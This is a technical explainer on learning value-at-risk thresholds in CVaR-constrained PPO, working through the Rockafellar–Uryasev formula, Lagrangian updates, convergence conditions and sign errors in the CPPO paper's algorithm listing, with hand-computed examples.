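# Learned value-at-risk thresholds in PPO with CVaR constraints

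## Tail risk, the threshold formula and clipped policy steps

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that it trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Ordinary PPO raises the average score but does not account for how bad the worst runs are. Some versions also limit how bad those runs are on average, as measured by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced one such version, CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization (CPPO), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* and tested it on simulated robots.

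CPPO learns one extra number, a threshold, and penalises only the part of a run's cost that lies above it. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the underlying formula for investment portfolios. The best threshold for a fixed cost distribution is a particular quantile of it. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training, so the quantile moves and the threshold has to follow it.

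### Policies, episodes and average costs

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or *state*. An *episode* is one complete run, say one attempt by a robot to walk until it falls over or time runs out. Each step brings a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task, and the total over an episode is the *return*. Many safety problems add a second number at each step, a *cost*, for events such as a collision. The *episode cost* C is the total of these costs over one episode. (Papers often discount, which means multiplying later rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that passes. The formulas below work the same way with or without it.)

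The policy and the environment are both stochastic, so the episode cost C varies between episodes even when the policy is fixed. A safety limit must therefore apply to some feature of the distribution of C.

The usual constraint limits the mean cost of an episode. Training seeks the highest expected return among policies with E[C] ≤ ℓ, where E[·] is the average over all the episodes a policy could produce and ℓ is the cost limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts from this formulation, then replaces the limit on the mean with a limit on the upper tail of the costs. Its examples of what a tail limit should prevent are a margin call in trading and a movement that destroys part of a robot.

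A limit on the mean cost ignores how costs are spread across episodes. In an invented example, a steady policy has a cost of 4 in half of its episodes and 6 in the other half, while an erratic policy has a cost of 0 in 95 percent of its episodes and 100 in the remaining 5 percent. Both have a mean cost of 5, so both satisfy a limit of ℓ = 6 on the expected cost. This is appropriate if the cost is electricity, because only the total matters, but not if a cost of 100 stands for a wrecked robot. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, called the expectation a "feeble" measure of risk because good outcomes only have to balance out the bad ones in the long run.

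### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A tail limit applies to the worst episodes, and the *tail fraction* ε is their share of all episodes. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) marks where that tail begins. It is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the episode cost C, which is the smallest z for which the probability of C ≤ z is at least 1 − ε. Requiring VaR ≤ ℓ is the same as requiring that at most a fraction ε of episodes have a cost above ℓ.

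*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. With ε = 0.05, the steady policy's VaR and CVaR are both 6. The erratic policy has a CVaR of 100, but its VaR is 0 because 95 percent of its episodes cost nothing. The erratic policy therefore looks safer by VaR, and it would even if the disasters cost 10,000 each.

This can happen with real instruments too. In one of their hedging tests on a portfolio of derivatives, Rockafellar and Uryasev found a position with a VaR of −205,927 at ε = 0.05, which means a 95 percent probability of gaining at least 205,927. Its CVaR, the average loss in the other 5 percent of cases, was 1,183,040.

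VaR still has the advantage of being easier to estimate stably, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. A few extreme outcomes hardly change a quantile, but CVaR depends on how large those outcomes are. With 100 episodes and ε = 0.05, the CVaR estimate uses only five of them, so one unusual crash can change it a lot. Tangri and Calliess likewise say that CVaR estimates in reinforcement learning become unstable as the tail fraction shrinks.

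CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same ε, since the mean of the tail cannot be below the point where the tail begins. Any policy that keeps CVaR under ℓ therefore keeps VaR under ℓ. The CVaR limit allows fewer policies, because a policy with rare but very large costs can meet the VaR limit and fail the CVaR limit.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR straight from its definition takes two stages: find the quantile, then average the costs beyond it. That is easy for a fixed list of numbers and awkward inside an optimisation, where every change to the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev turns the two stages into one minimisation over a single number, the threshold η:

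CVaR = min over η of F(η), where F(η) = η + (1/ε) · E[max(0, C − η)]

The term max(0, C − η) is the *hinge penalty*. It is zero when an episode's cost C is at most η, and otherwise it equals the excess, C − η. F is the sum of η and 1/ε times this penalty, so raising η increases the first term and reduces the second.

To see where the minimum lies, raise η by a tiny amount d. The first term of F goes up by d. In every episode that costs more than η, the hinge penalty goes down by d, and in all other episodes it stays at zero. The average hinge penalty therefore falls by d times the *exceedance probability* P(C > η), and dividing by ε gives the change in the second term. Altogether:

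slope of F at η = 1 − P(C > η)/ε

The slope of F is negative if more than a fraction ε of episodes have a cost above η, and positive if fewer do. It is zero when the fraction equals ε, which happens when η is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost. Raising η never increases the fraction of episodes above it, so the slope never decreases. F is therefore convex, and any local minimum that a search finds is also a global minimum.

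The minimum value is the CVaR. When η is at the quantile, a fraction ε of episodes have costs above η, so the average hinge penalty is ε times the mean excess over η in that tail. Dividing by ε gives the mean excess, and adding η gives the mean cost in the tail.

F rises much faster as the threshold η moves far below the minimum than as it moves far above it. Far above, where no episode exceeds η, the slope is 1. Far below, where every episode does, the slope is 1 − 1/ε, which is −4 for ε = 0.2 and −19 for ε = 0.05.

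The formula suits learning algorithms because F is the expectation of a quantity computed from each episode separately. An algorithm can estimate F by averaging that quantity over a batch of episodes, without sorting the costs or knowing the quantile beforehand.

### Ten episodes worked through

Suppose a policy produces ten episodes with costs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20, and let ε = 0.2. The worst fifth consists of the episodes with costs 12 and 20, so the sample's CVaR is 16, compared with a mean of 6.1 over all ten. The formula becomes η plus half the sum of the hinge penalties, because 1/ε is 5 and the average divides by 10. At η = 8, the nonzero penalties are 4 and 12, so F(8) = 8 + 16/2 = 16.

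| Threshold η | Share of episodes above η | F(η) | Slope just to the right of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 30.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 18 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 17 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

F reaches 16 at η = 8 and stays there until η = 12, because no episode has a cost between those values and the share above the threshold remains at exactly 0.2. Every threshold in this range gives the correct CVaR. Rockafellar states that, in general, the minimising thresholds always form a closed interval, usually a single point, and that VaR is its left end. VaR is 8 here, but a learned threshold of 11 would do no harm, so distance from the quantile can be a misleading measure of a threshold's quality.

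The CVaR is the minimum of F over all thresholds, so if F(η) ≤ ℓ at any one threshold, the CVaR is within the limit too. A misplaced threshold can only make the constraint look harder to satisfy. With ℓ = 17, for example, the ten episodes meet the limit, and F is at most 17 for any threshold between 6 and 14, but at η = 5 it is 18 and the policy appears to violate the constraint. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for data that arrive one item at a time, where a threshold far from the best one overstates the CVaR and leads to needless caution. The guarantee applies to the exact expectation, or to a fixed list of episodes like this one. A small batch can miss the rare disasters, which makes F too low at every threshold.

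With ε = 0.2, the tail of the ten-episode sample held exactly two episodes. With ε = 0.25 it holds two and a half, so the correct CVaR counts the episodes with costs 20 and 12 in full and the one with cost 8 by half, which gives (20 + 12 + 4)/2.5 = 14.4. The formula handles the split automatically, since F(8) = 8 + 16/2.5 = 14.4, and 8 is the only minimiser. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such cases, because the original paper had assumed that no single cost value has positive probability.

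CVaR is often defined as the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR. This is correct for continuous costs, but for the ten episodes with ε = 0.2 it averages 8, 12 and 20 to give 13.3 instead of the correct 16. Sarykalin and colleagues call this mean "lower CVaR". Ying and colleagues also define CVaR this way, but the error does not affect what CPPO computes because they build the algorithm on the minimisation formula.

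### How PPO changes a policy

In each round, PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, improves the policy on that batch with many small gradient steps, and then discards the batch. Because the batch was collected with the old policy, it is a poor guide to what the new policy will do after a large change, and performance can collapse.

For each action in the batch, PPO uses two numbers. The *advantage* A estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The *probability ratio* r is the probability that the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Without any safeguard, the algorithm would maximise the average of r · A, making good actions likelier and bad ones rarer without end. PPO maximises the average of this instead:

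min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A )

Here clip(r, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) means r held within the range from 1 − κ to 1 + κ. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page in the documentation of its Spinning Up code, gives 0.2 as the default for κ. (Ying and colleagues built CPPO on the same code.)

For an action with A = 3, the expression rises from 3 to 3.6 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. It is still 3.6 at a ratio of 1.5, so raising the ratio past 1.2 gains nothing. For a bad action with A = −3, the expression improves from −3 to −2.4 as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, and then it stops improving. If the ratio instead rises to 1.5, the expression drops to −4.5. Clipping does not limit this loss, so the next gradient step will push the action's probability back down.

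Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but doesn't bound the change itself. Once an action's term has gone flat, it does nothing to pull the ratio back, and gradient steps for other actions can move the ratio further because they adjust the same neural network. OpenAI warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. Its code allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch but stops early if the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds a set value.

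The clipping also does not take episode costs into account. An episode may contain a thousand actions, and small changes in their probabilities can add up to a large change in the distribution of C, including the quantile that the threshold is meant to track.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

The clipped objective has no place for a constraint. The standard remedy is a *multiplier*, a weight λ ≥ 0 that converts the constraint into a penalty. Writing J for the expected return, the policy now maximises

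J − λ · (F(η) − ℓ)

With λ = 2, the policy gives up as much as two units of return to lower F by one unit. Nobody knows in advance which weight will bring F down to ℓ and no further, so the algorithm adjusts the weight as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (F(η) − ℓ))

While F exceeds the limit, λ grows and the policy is pushed harder to reduce its worst costs. When F is below the limit, λ shrinks, possibly to zero, and the policy is free to pursue reward. This idea comes from constrained optimisation, where λ can be seen as the choice of an opponent who tries to make the expression above as small as possible. The opponent would choose a huge λ if the policy violates the limit, and zero if F is below it. A policy therefore has to respect the limit to do well against this opponent.

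The threshold η also affects the update to λ. For the earlier ten episodes, whose true CVaR is 16, suppose the step size is 0.1 and the limit ℓ is 17. At η = 8, F is 16 and λ falls by 0.1. At η = 5, F is 18 and λ rises by 0.1, although the policy is the same and complies with the limit.

A multiplier adjusts after violations occur. Tangri and Calliess note that multiplier methods do not bound how badly a policy may break its limit during training. Their own algorithm builds on Constrained Policy Optimization, which includes the limit as a constraint in each policy update and has a worst-case bound on the violation.

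### Signs and symbols

The CPPO paper uses no separate cost signal. Its constraint applies to the return D and requires the worst episodes to earn at least β on average, so CPPO guards against accidents only to the extent that they lower the reward. Setting C = −D puts the constraint in the form used above. An episode with a return of 3,000 then has a cost of −3,000, and a requirement that the worst episodes return at least 2,000 on average becomes a cost limit of −2,000.

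| Meaning | Symbol here | In the CPPO paper | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of an episode | cost C | return D | C = −D |
| Size of the tail | tail fraction ε | confidence level α | ε = 1 − α |
| Limit | largest CVaR ℓ | lowest tail return β | ℓ = −β |
| Threshold | η | η | opposite sign |
| Multiplier | λ | λ | same |
| PPO's clip range | κ | ε | same value |

Two entries, ε and η, are easy to misread. The letter ε is the clip range in the detailed listing of CPPO, but the tail fraction here. The sign of η also changes. If the tail begins at a return of 2,200, the ideal threshold is 2,200 in the CPPO paper and −2,200 here. With these substitutions, the paper's constraint, (1/(1 − α)) · E[max(0, η − D)] − η ≤ −β, becomes F(η) ≤ ℓ. The original finance papers use different letters again. For example, Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper uses β for the confidence level and α for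 the threshold.

Here CPPO always means the CVaR algorithm of Ying and colleagues. Several unrelated algorithms called Constrained PPO have the same abbreviation. Many of them limit the expected cost and have no threshold to learn.

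## The joint problem in policy, threshold and multiplier

The idea of learning the threshold together with the policy comes from *policy gradient* methods older than PPO. Policy gradient methods, including PPO, change a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that improves its estimated score. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) treats the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold as one more parameter to learn. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step in a stochastic environment. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) then allows the constrained cost to differ from the quantity that the policy optimises. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) also constrains CVaR, but treats the threshold as part of a procedure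 for estimating it.

### Moving the minimum out of the constraint

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for its expected return. The function F from the previous section now depends on the policy as well as the threshold, because the policy determines the distribution of C. The original problem is:

maximise J(θ) over θ, subject to (min over η of F(θ, η)) ≤ ℓ

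Here every candidate policy needs its own minimisation over η before anyone can tell whether it complies. The joint problem removes this inner step:

maximise J(θ) over θ and η together, subject to F(θ, η) ≤ ℓ

Chow and colleagues show that the two problems are equivalent. If a policy satisfies the original constraint, setting η to the policy's VaR makes F equal to its CVaR, so the pair satisfies the joint constraint. Conversely, if F(θ, η) ≤ ℓ, the policy's CVaR is also at most ℓ, because CVaR is the minimum of F over η. Both problems therefore allow the same policies, and since J does not depend on η, they have the same best return.

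The joint problem allows η to differ from the quantile, as the range of acceptable thresholds in the ten-episode example showed. It requires η to minimise F only when the policy's CVaR equals ℓ exactly.

### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

Adding the multiplier gives the *Lagrangian*, a single function of all three variables:

L(θ, η, λ) = J(θ) − λ · (η + (1/ε) · E[max(0, C − η)] − ℓ)

Training adjusts the policy and the threshold to increase L and the multiplier to decrease it. Chow et al. and the CPPO paper write L with the opposite sign, which reverses these directions. In each round, Chow et al.'s algorithm collects N episodes with the current policy and uses them to estimate all three gradients.

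For the threshold, consider the hinge penalty of a single episode as a function of η. It falls with slope −1 while η is below C and is flat once η is above C. At η = C it has a corner and therefore no derivative. A *subgradient* takes the derivative's place there: it is the slope of any line that touches the function at the corner and never rises above it. Here every number from −1 to 0 qualifies. Chow and colleagues choose −1, which means that an episode costing exactly η counts as part of the tail. With step size a, the update is:

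new η = η − a · λ · (1 − (share of episodes with C ≥ η)/ε)

In the ten-episode sample with ε = 0.2, three episodes have a cost of at least 8, so the bracket at η = 8 is 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5. η therefore rises into the flat stretch between 8 and 12, where the bracket is zero. Choosing a subgradient of 0 would have left η at 8, which is equally correct. For continuous costs, exact ties have probability zero, so the choice makes no difference.

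With ε = 0.05, an episode above the threshold η raises η 19 times as much as an episode below it lowers η.

The policy's gradient looks harder, since changing θ changes which episodes occur. The *score function* method handles this. For any quantity g that depends on the episode ξ, the expectation is the sum of P(ξ) · g(ξ) over all possible episodes, where P(ξ) is the probability of the episode under the policy. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, so the gradient of the expectation is the expectation of g · ∇ log P. The logarithm turns the probability of the whole episode into a sum over its steps. The terms for the environment's behaviour do not contain θ and drop out, leaving only the policy's own action probabilities π(action | state). With R for the return of an episode, the result is:

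∇L with respect to θ = E[ (R − (λ/ε) · max(0, C − η)) · (sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)) ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the return reduced for episodes whose cost exceeds η. With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and η = 8, the return falls by 10 for the episode with cost 12 and by 30 for the one with cost 20, and the other eight returns are unchanged. If η is above every cost in the batch, the constraint does not affect the policy update. The corner in the hinge is not a problem here because the method never differentiates the penalty.

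The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(F − ℓ), so gradient descent on λ gives the multiplier rule from the previous section. Chow and colleagues also cap λ. If λ settles at the cap, their algorithm doubles the cap and continues.

The update for the threshold η is multiplied by λ, so η stops moving whenever λ is zero. Prashanth's algorithm updates η without this factor. Its Lagrangian contains the CVaR itself, so the only variables are θ and λ. The algorithm estimates the CVaR with two separate running updates. One moves η towards the quantile, and the other averages η + (1/ε) · max(0, C − η) over successive episodes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), a survey, also presents the constrained problem with a separate quantile estimate.

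If the policy drifts over the limit ℓ, an exactly estimated F also exceeds ℓ, so λ becomes positive and the frozen threshold starts to move again.

### Why the threshold has to move fastest

Chow and colleagues require all three step sizes to shrink over the rounds k = 1, 2, 3, .... Each must shrink slowly enough that its sum is infinite, so that the variable can travel any distance, and fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, so that sampling noise dies out. The multiplier's step size must also become negligible compared with the policy's, and the policy's compared with the threshold's. For example, step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the threshold, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier meet these conditions. After 100,000 rounds, the threshold's step size is ten times the policy's and a hundred times the multiplier's.

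This separation lets the proof treat one variable at a time. On the threshold's timescale, the policy and the multiplier barely change, so η minimises an almost fixed convex function and settles at the quantile. On the policy's timescale, η is already at the current quantile. The policy update needs this because the gradient of F with respect to the policy equals the gradient of the CVaR only when η minimises F. At other thresholds, the update lowers an upper bound on the CVaR instead. The multiplier moves slowest so that F − ℓ is evaluated for a policy that has already adapted to the current penalty. A faster multiplier could keep growing while the policy was still adapting, and overshoot.

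Under these conditions, Chow and colleagues conclude that the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded costs, a maximum episode length and action probabilities that vary smoothly with θ. At least one policy must also stay strictly below the limit. Their actor-critic algorithms, which learn a prediction of future costs alongside the policy, need further assumptions, including that the prediction error goes to zero.

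The point reached is a *local saddle point* of L, where no small change to the policy or threshold raises L and no change to the multiplier lowers it. The proof establishes this only if λ settles below its cap. The constraint F ≤ ℓ then holds, because otherwise λ would still be rising. If F is strictly below ℓ, λ must be zero, because otherwise it would still be falling.

The proof is less secure in the step meant to show that learning ends at a local optimum and not merely at a point where the gradient vanishes. Chow and colleagues imagine starting from a better policy nearby and assume that learning would return to the same end point. This is true near a local optimum, but the step is supposed to prove that the end point is a local optimum, so it can't assume this.

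Prashanth uses four speeds because the quantile and the CVaR estimate each have their own. The paper only outlines the proof. A second version of the algorithm estimates the CVaR from a batch of episodes in each round. Its batches must grow without limit, because a fixed batch size would leave a lasting bias in the estimates.

### Convex in the threshold but not jointly

For a fixed policy, F is convex in η. It is not jointly convex in the policy and η, so learning can get stuck at a poor combination of policy and threshold.

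An invented example with two policies and ε = 0.5 shows this. Policy A has a cost of 4 in every episode, so its CVaR is 4. Policy B has a cost of 0 in three quarters of its episodes and 12 in the rest, so its CVaR is 6. The aim in this example is only to minimize the CVaR.

| Threshold η | F for policy A | F for policy B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
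| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If learning starts with policy B and η = 0, it stays there, because B has a lower F than A at η = 0 and η = 0 is the best threshold for B. Randomising does not help either, since choosing A in a small fraction p of the episodes raises F at η = 0 from 6 to 6 + 2p. Yet A with η = 4 is clearly better. The last column rises and then falls, so the function of η that remains after picking the best policy for each threshold is not convex.

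Bäuerle and Ott (2011) found the same in a casino game in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR). A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, with an 80 percent chance of winning each, and decides how much to bet every time. Bäuerle and Ott computed the lowest F that any betting strategy can reach at each threshold. The resulting curves were piecewise linear and in general not convex. Finding one point on such a curve means solving a complete decision problem.

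Chow and colleagues ran into local optima in their experiments. In one, a buyer watches a price that doubles or halves at each of up to 20 steps and decides when to buy. The limit on the CVaR was 3, with ε = 0.05. Using 500,000 simulated episodes, the basic policy gradient algorithm learned a policy with a mean cost of 2.00 and a CVaR of 2.00. One of the actor-critic algorithms reached a mean cost of 1.34 with a CVaR of 2.21. Both policies comply, but the first leaves a third of the limit unused and has a mean cost about 50 percent higher. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused slack to local optimality and suggest using it up by combining the cautious policy with an unconstrained one. This should work if the buyer picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode, because the CVaR changes continuously with the probability of picking each policy.

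However, local optima may not explain the whole difference between the two algorithms, because the actor-critic policies had an additional input based on the cost incurred so far.

### Why the policy may need to know the cost so far

When the aim is a low expected total cost, costs already incurred are irrelevant to the next decision, because no action can change them. The hinge penalty makes them relevant, because whether another unit of cost matters depends on how close the episode's accumulated cost is to the threshold.

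Suppose η = 8 and λ/ε = 2.5. Halfway through an episode, a robot has incurred a cost of either 0 or 6, with equal probability. It can take a slow path with a cost of 1 or a fast path with a cost of 5 and an extra reward of 2. After a cost of 0, the fast path brings the total to 5, with no penalty. After a cost of 6, the fast path brings the total to 11, and the penalty of 2.5 · 3 = 7.5 exceeds the reward, while the slow path brings the total to 7, with no penalty. The best policy therefore takes the fast path only after a cost of 0, which earns an extra reward of 1 on average. A policy that sees only the robot's position has to treat both cases alike. Always taking the fast path gives 2 − 7.5/2 = −1.75 on average, so its best choice is always the slow path, which earns no extra reward.

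Bäuerle and Ott extend the state with a number s, which starts at η and falls by the amount of each cost. With discounting, they also divide s by the discount factor at every step. The final value of s determines the hinge penalty, max(0, −s). For a fixed η, minimising the expected penalty then becomes an ordinary decision problem. If an optimal policy exists, there is one that uses only the current state, s and the time step.

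Chow and colleagues use this extended state in their actor-critic algorithms but not in their basic policy gradient algorithm, whose guarantee therefore covers only local optimality among policies that ignore the running cost. Ying and colleagues also define the policy in CPPO as a function of the current state alone. The gradient formula above remains valid for such policies, but the best policy that meets the limit may not be among them. The expected penalty from a given state also depends on the running cost, so a learned prediction without that input can only average over the different ways of reaching the state.

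Costs below the threshold don't count towards the penalty. In one example from Bäuerle and Ott, two plans have the same CVaR of 0.4, although one incurs an avoidable cost of 0.5 in the luckier half of its episodes. The constraint does not penalize such avoidable costs, so only the return can discourage them.

### Whether the Lagrangian solves the original problem

The algorithms search for the multiplier that minimizes the highest achievable L. This search is a *relaxation* of the constrained problem, and its value can exceed the best return of any policy that meets the limit by an amount called the *duality gap*. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) object that work on return-based risk limits, including that of Chow and colleagues, had shown no meaningful relation between the constrained problem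 and its relaxation.

A small invented case shows how a gap arises. Let ℓ = 10, and suppose there are only three policies:

- a bold one with a return of 10 and a CVaR of 20
- a moderate one with a return of 4 and a CVaR of 10
- a timid one with a return of 2 and a CVaR of 4

The moderate policy is the best one that meets the constraint. With η at each policy's quantile, L is 10 − 10λ for the bold policy, 4 for the moderate one and 2 + 6λ for the timid one. The bold policy has the highest L when λ is below 0.5, and the timid one when λ is above 0.5. At 0.5 they tie at 5, which leaves a gap of 1 above the moderate policy's 4. No multiplier gives the moderate policy the highest L, and λ can oscillate around 0.5 while the policy switches between bold and timid.

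If the limit were on the mean cost, randomising would close this gap. If the bold policy had a mean cost of 20 and the timid one 4, choosing the bold policy in three eighths of the episodes and the timid one in the rest would give a mean cost of 10 and a return of 5. The CVaR of a mixture, however, is not the weighted average of the policies' CVaRs. In the earlier example, replacing a third of policy B's episodes with A's raises the CVaR from 6 to 6.67, even though A's CVaR is 4.

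The difficulty comes from the threshold, because at a fixed η, F is an expected cost. Lee and colleagues prove that there is no duality gap at a fixed threshold if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. Their proof is for their own formulation, which applies the risk measure to the rewards of single steps. To get an exact result for the whole problem, they make the search over thresholds the outermost one, whereas in the algorithm of Chow and colleagues it is the innermost.

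The objection is right about global optima, for which Chow and colleagues give no bound on the gap, but overstated for local optima. The joint problem is equivalent to the original, and Lee and colleagues base one of their own proofs on that argument. A local saddle point gives a locally optimal policy, but a non-convex problem may have no such saddle point. The convergence proof also includes the claim that the optimal policy changes continuously with λ, but in the three-policy example it jumps.

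### Conditions that PPO versions drop

The convergence theorem does not apply to PPO, even with the same Lagrangian. PPO implementations commonly use constant step sizes or reduce them on a schedule chosen for convenience. With constant step sizes, sampling noise persists, and the threshold can update faster than the policy only by a fixed ratio. CPPO has separate learning rates for the threshold, policy, multiplier and value function, but separate rates alone do not guarantee the ordering of update speeds that the proof requires.

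The theorem also assumes one gradient step per batch of fresh episodes. PPO takes many steps on the same batch, so after the first step the episodes no longer come from the current policy. If the algorithm updates the threshold once per batch and the policy up to 80 times, the policy may well change faster than the threshold.

PPO also does not follow the plain gradient of L. Clipping removes the contribution of some actions, and Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. How fast a variable changes therefore depends on more than its learning rate. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed limit ℓ, whereas CPPO adjusts its limit during training according to the returns of recent episodes.

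## One training iteration of CPPO, line by line

The appendix of the CPPO paper lists everything the algorithm does in one round of training. Ying and colleagues take the threshold and multiplier updates directly from the Lagrangian, replace the reward part of the policy gradient with PPO's clipped objective, and reset the cost limit after every round. Rewritten for costs, and with two signs corrected, a round has six steps:

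1. Collect N episodes with the current policy. Compute the cost C = −D of each episode and the advantage A of each action.
2. Update the threshold: new η = η − a · λ · (1 − (share of episodes with C ≥ η)/ε), where a is a step size.
3. Move the policy parameters θ along the gradient of the clipped objective, minus (λ/ε) times the average over episodes of max(0, C − η) · ∇ log P(episode).
4. Update the multiplier: new λ = λ + b · (F(η) − ℓ), where b is a step size and F is the estimate from the batch.
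5. Train the *value function*, a neural network that predicts the future return from each state, on the returns in the batch. The advantage estimates depend on it.
6. Set the limit ℓ for the next round to the mean cost of the K worst episodes in the batch.

The listing updates η first, so the policy and λ updates use the new threshold. The shorter summary in the main text could also mean that CPPO computes all the gradients from the old values. Either way, the λ update uses episodes collected before the policy changed, so an improvement in the policy only affects λ one iteration later.

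### Errors in the printed listing

As printed, the policy update subtracts the gradient of the clipped objective instead of adding it, which would make good actions less likely. The value function update adds the gradient of the squared prediction error instead of subtracting it, which would make the predictions worse. The signs for the threshold, the multiplier and the hinge penalty are correct.

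The two sign errors in the listing are almost certainly misprints, not errors in the program that produced the results. CPPO's code extends Spinning Up, whose PPO has both signs right, and an agent trained with the printed signs could hardly have learned to walk. Anyone who implements CPPO from the listing still has to correct both signs.

The listing also omits the max(0, ·) that keeps λ nonnegative, although the paper's optimisation problem requires λ ≥ 0. A negative λ would reward the policy for its worst episodes and push the threshold away from the quantile.

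### One round by hand

Ying and colleagues give no values for ε, K, N or the learning rates, so the settings here are invented. The ten episodes have costs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20, and ε = 0.2. The iteration starts with threshold η = 5 and multiplier λ = 0.5, and their step sizes are 2 and 0.1. With K = 3 and the same ten costs in the previous batch, the limit ℓ is the mean of the three highest costs, 8, 12 and 20, which is 13.33.

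Five of the ten episodes have a cost of at least 5, so the bracket in the threshold update is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. The threshold rises by 2 · 0.5 · 1.5 = 1.5, from 5 to 6.5.

For the policy update, λ/ε is 2.5. Three episodes have a penalty:

| Episode cost C | Hinge penalty at η = 6.5 | Weight on every action in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 (seven episodes) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 13.75 |
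| 20 | 13.5 | 33.75 |

The policy gradient step makes the actions in these three episodes less likely, in proportion to the weights. The clipped objective acts on all ten episodes at the same time.

The hinge penalties add up to 20.5, so F = 6.5 + 20.5/2 = 16.75. This exceeds the limit by 3.42, so λ rises from 0.5 to 0.84. With the old threshold of 5, F would have been 18 and λ would have risen to 0.97. The limit for the next round stays at 13.33 because the worst three episodes are the same.

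### The penalty is outside the clip

The penalty term in step 3 has no probability ratio and no clipping.

As printed, the listing makes one policy update per batch. When that update is computed, the new and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the penalty has the correct gradient. But Spinning Up's PPO source code (*spinup.algos.ppo.ppo 源代码*) allows up to 80 policy steps per batch, and from the second step on, the penalty's gradient can be wrong because the penalty omits the ratio.

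Policies for simulated robots usually draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output. The penalty pushes the mean away from an action in a penalised episode, in proportion to the distance between them. If nothing else acts on the mean, each step multiplies this distance by a constant factor. With a factor of 1.05, a distance of one standard deviation grows about 50-fold in 80 steps.

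Multiplying the gradient by a probability ratio would weaken the push as the action became rarer. The ratio falls to 0.22 when the distance reaches two standard deviations, and to 0.02 at three. With a clip range of κ = 0.2, the push would end at 1.2 standard deviations, where the ratio falls to 0.8.

Reusing the batch also lets uninformative penalties change the policy. Suppose every episode had the same penalty w. It can't show which actions were bad, so it should not change the policy. In the first step it doesn't, on average, because the expected value of ∇ log π under the current policy is zero. In later steps, the algorithm lowers w times the average of log π(new policy) over actions from the old policy. This is the same as raising the KL divergence between the two policies, so the penalty pushes the new policy away from the old one. Using the probability ratio instead of log π avoids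 this, because the average ratio over the old policy's actions is always 1.

Real penalties vary, but their average is nonzero (5.1 for the weights in the worked example). Spinning Up's early stopping, with a default KL target of 0.01, limits the damage but also ends learning from the batch's rewards early.

### The size of the penalty

Step 3 combines two terms in different units. Spinning Up rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the hinge penalty stays in the units of the return. Doubling all rewards would leave the first term unchanged and double the second, so λ no longer equals the amount of return the policy should give up to lower F by one unit.

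In simulated walking tasks, where returns reach several thousand, an episode might fall 500 short of the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, its penalty weight would be 5,000, compared with a typical advantage of about 1.

The printed listing makes the imbalance worse. It averages the clipped objective over all N · T steps, where T is the episode length, but divides the penalty only by N. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1,000. The difference in divisors may be another misprint. λ could in principle compensate by settling at a value 1,000 times smaller, but the threshold's update contains λ, so the threshold would then also move 1,000 times more slowly.

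Ying and colleagues use Adam, which does not restore the balance between the terms. It rescales their combined gradient, so the larger term still determines the direction. Adam also takes smaller steps for a while after a batch with a very bad episode.

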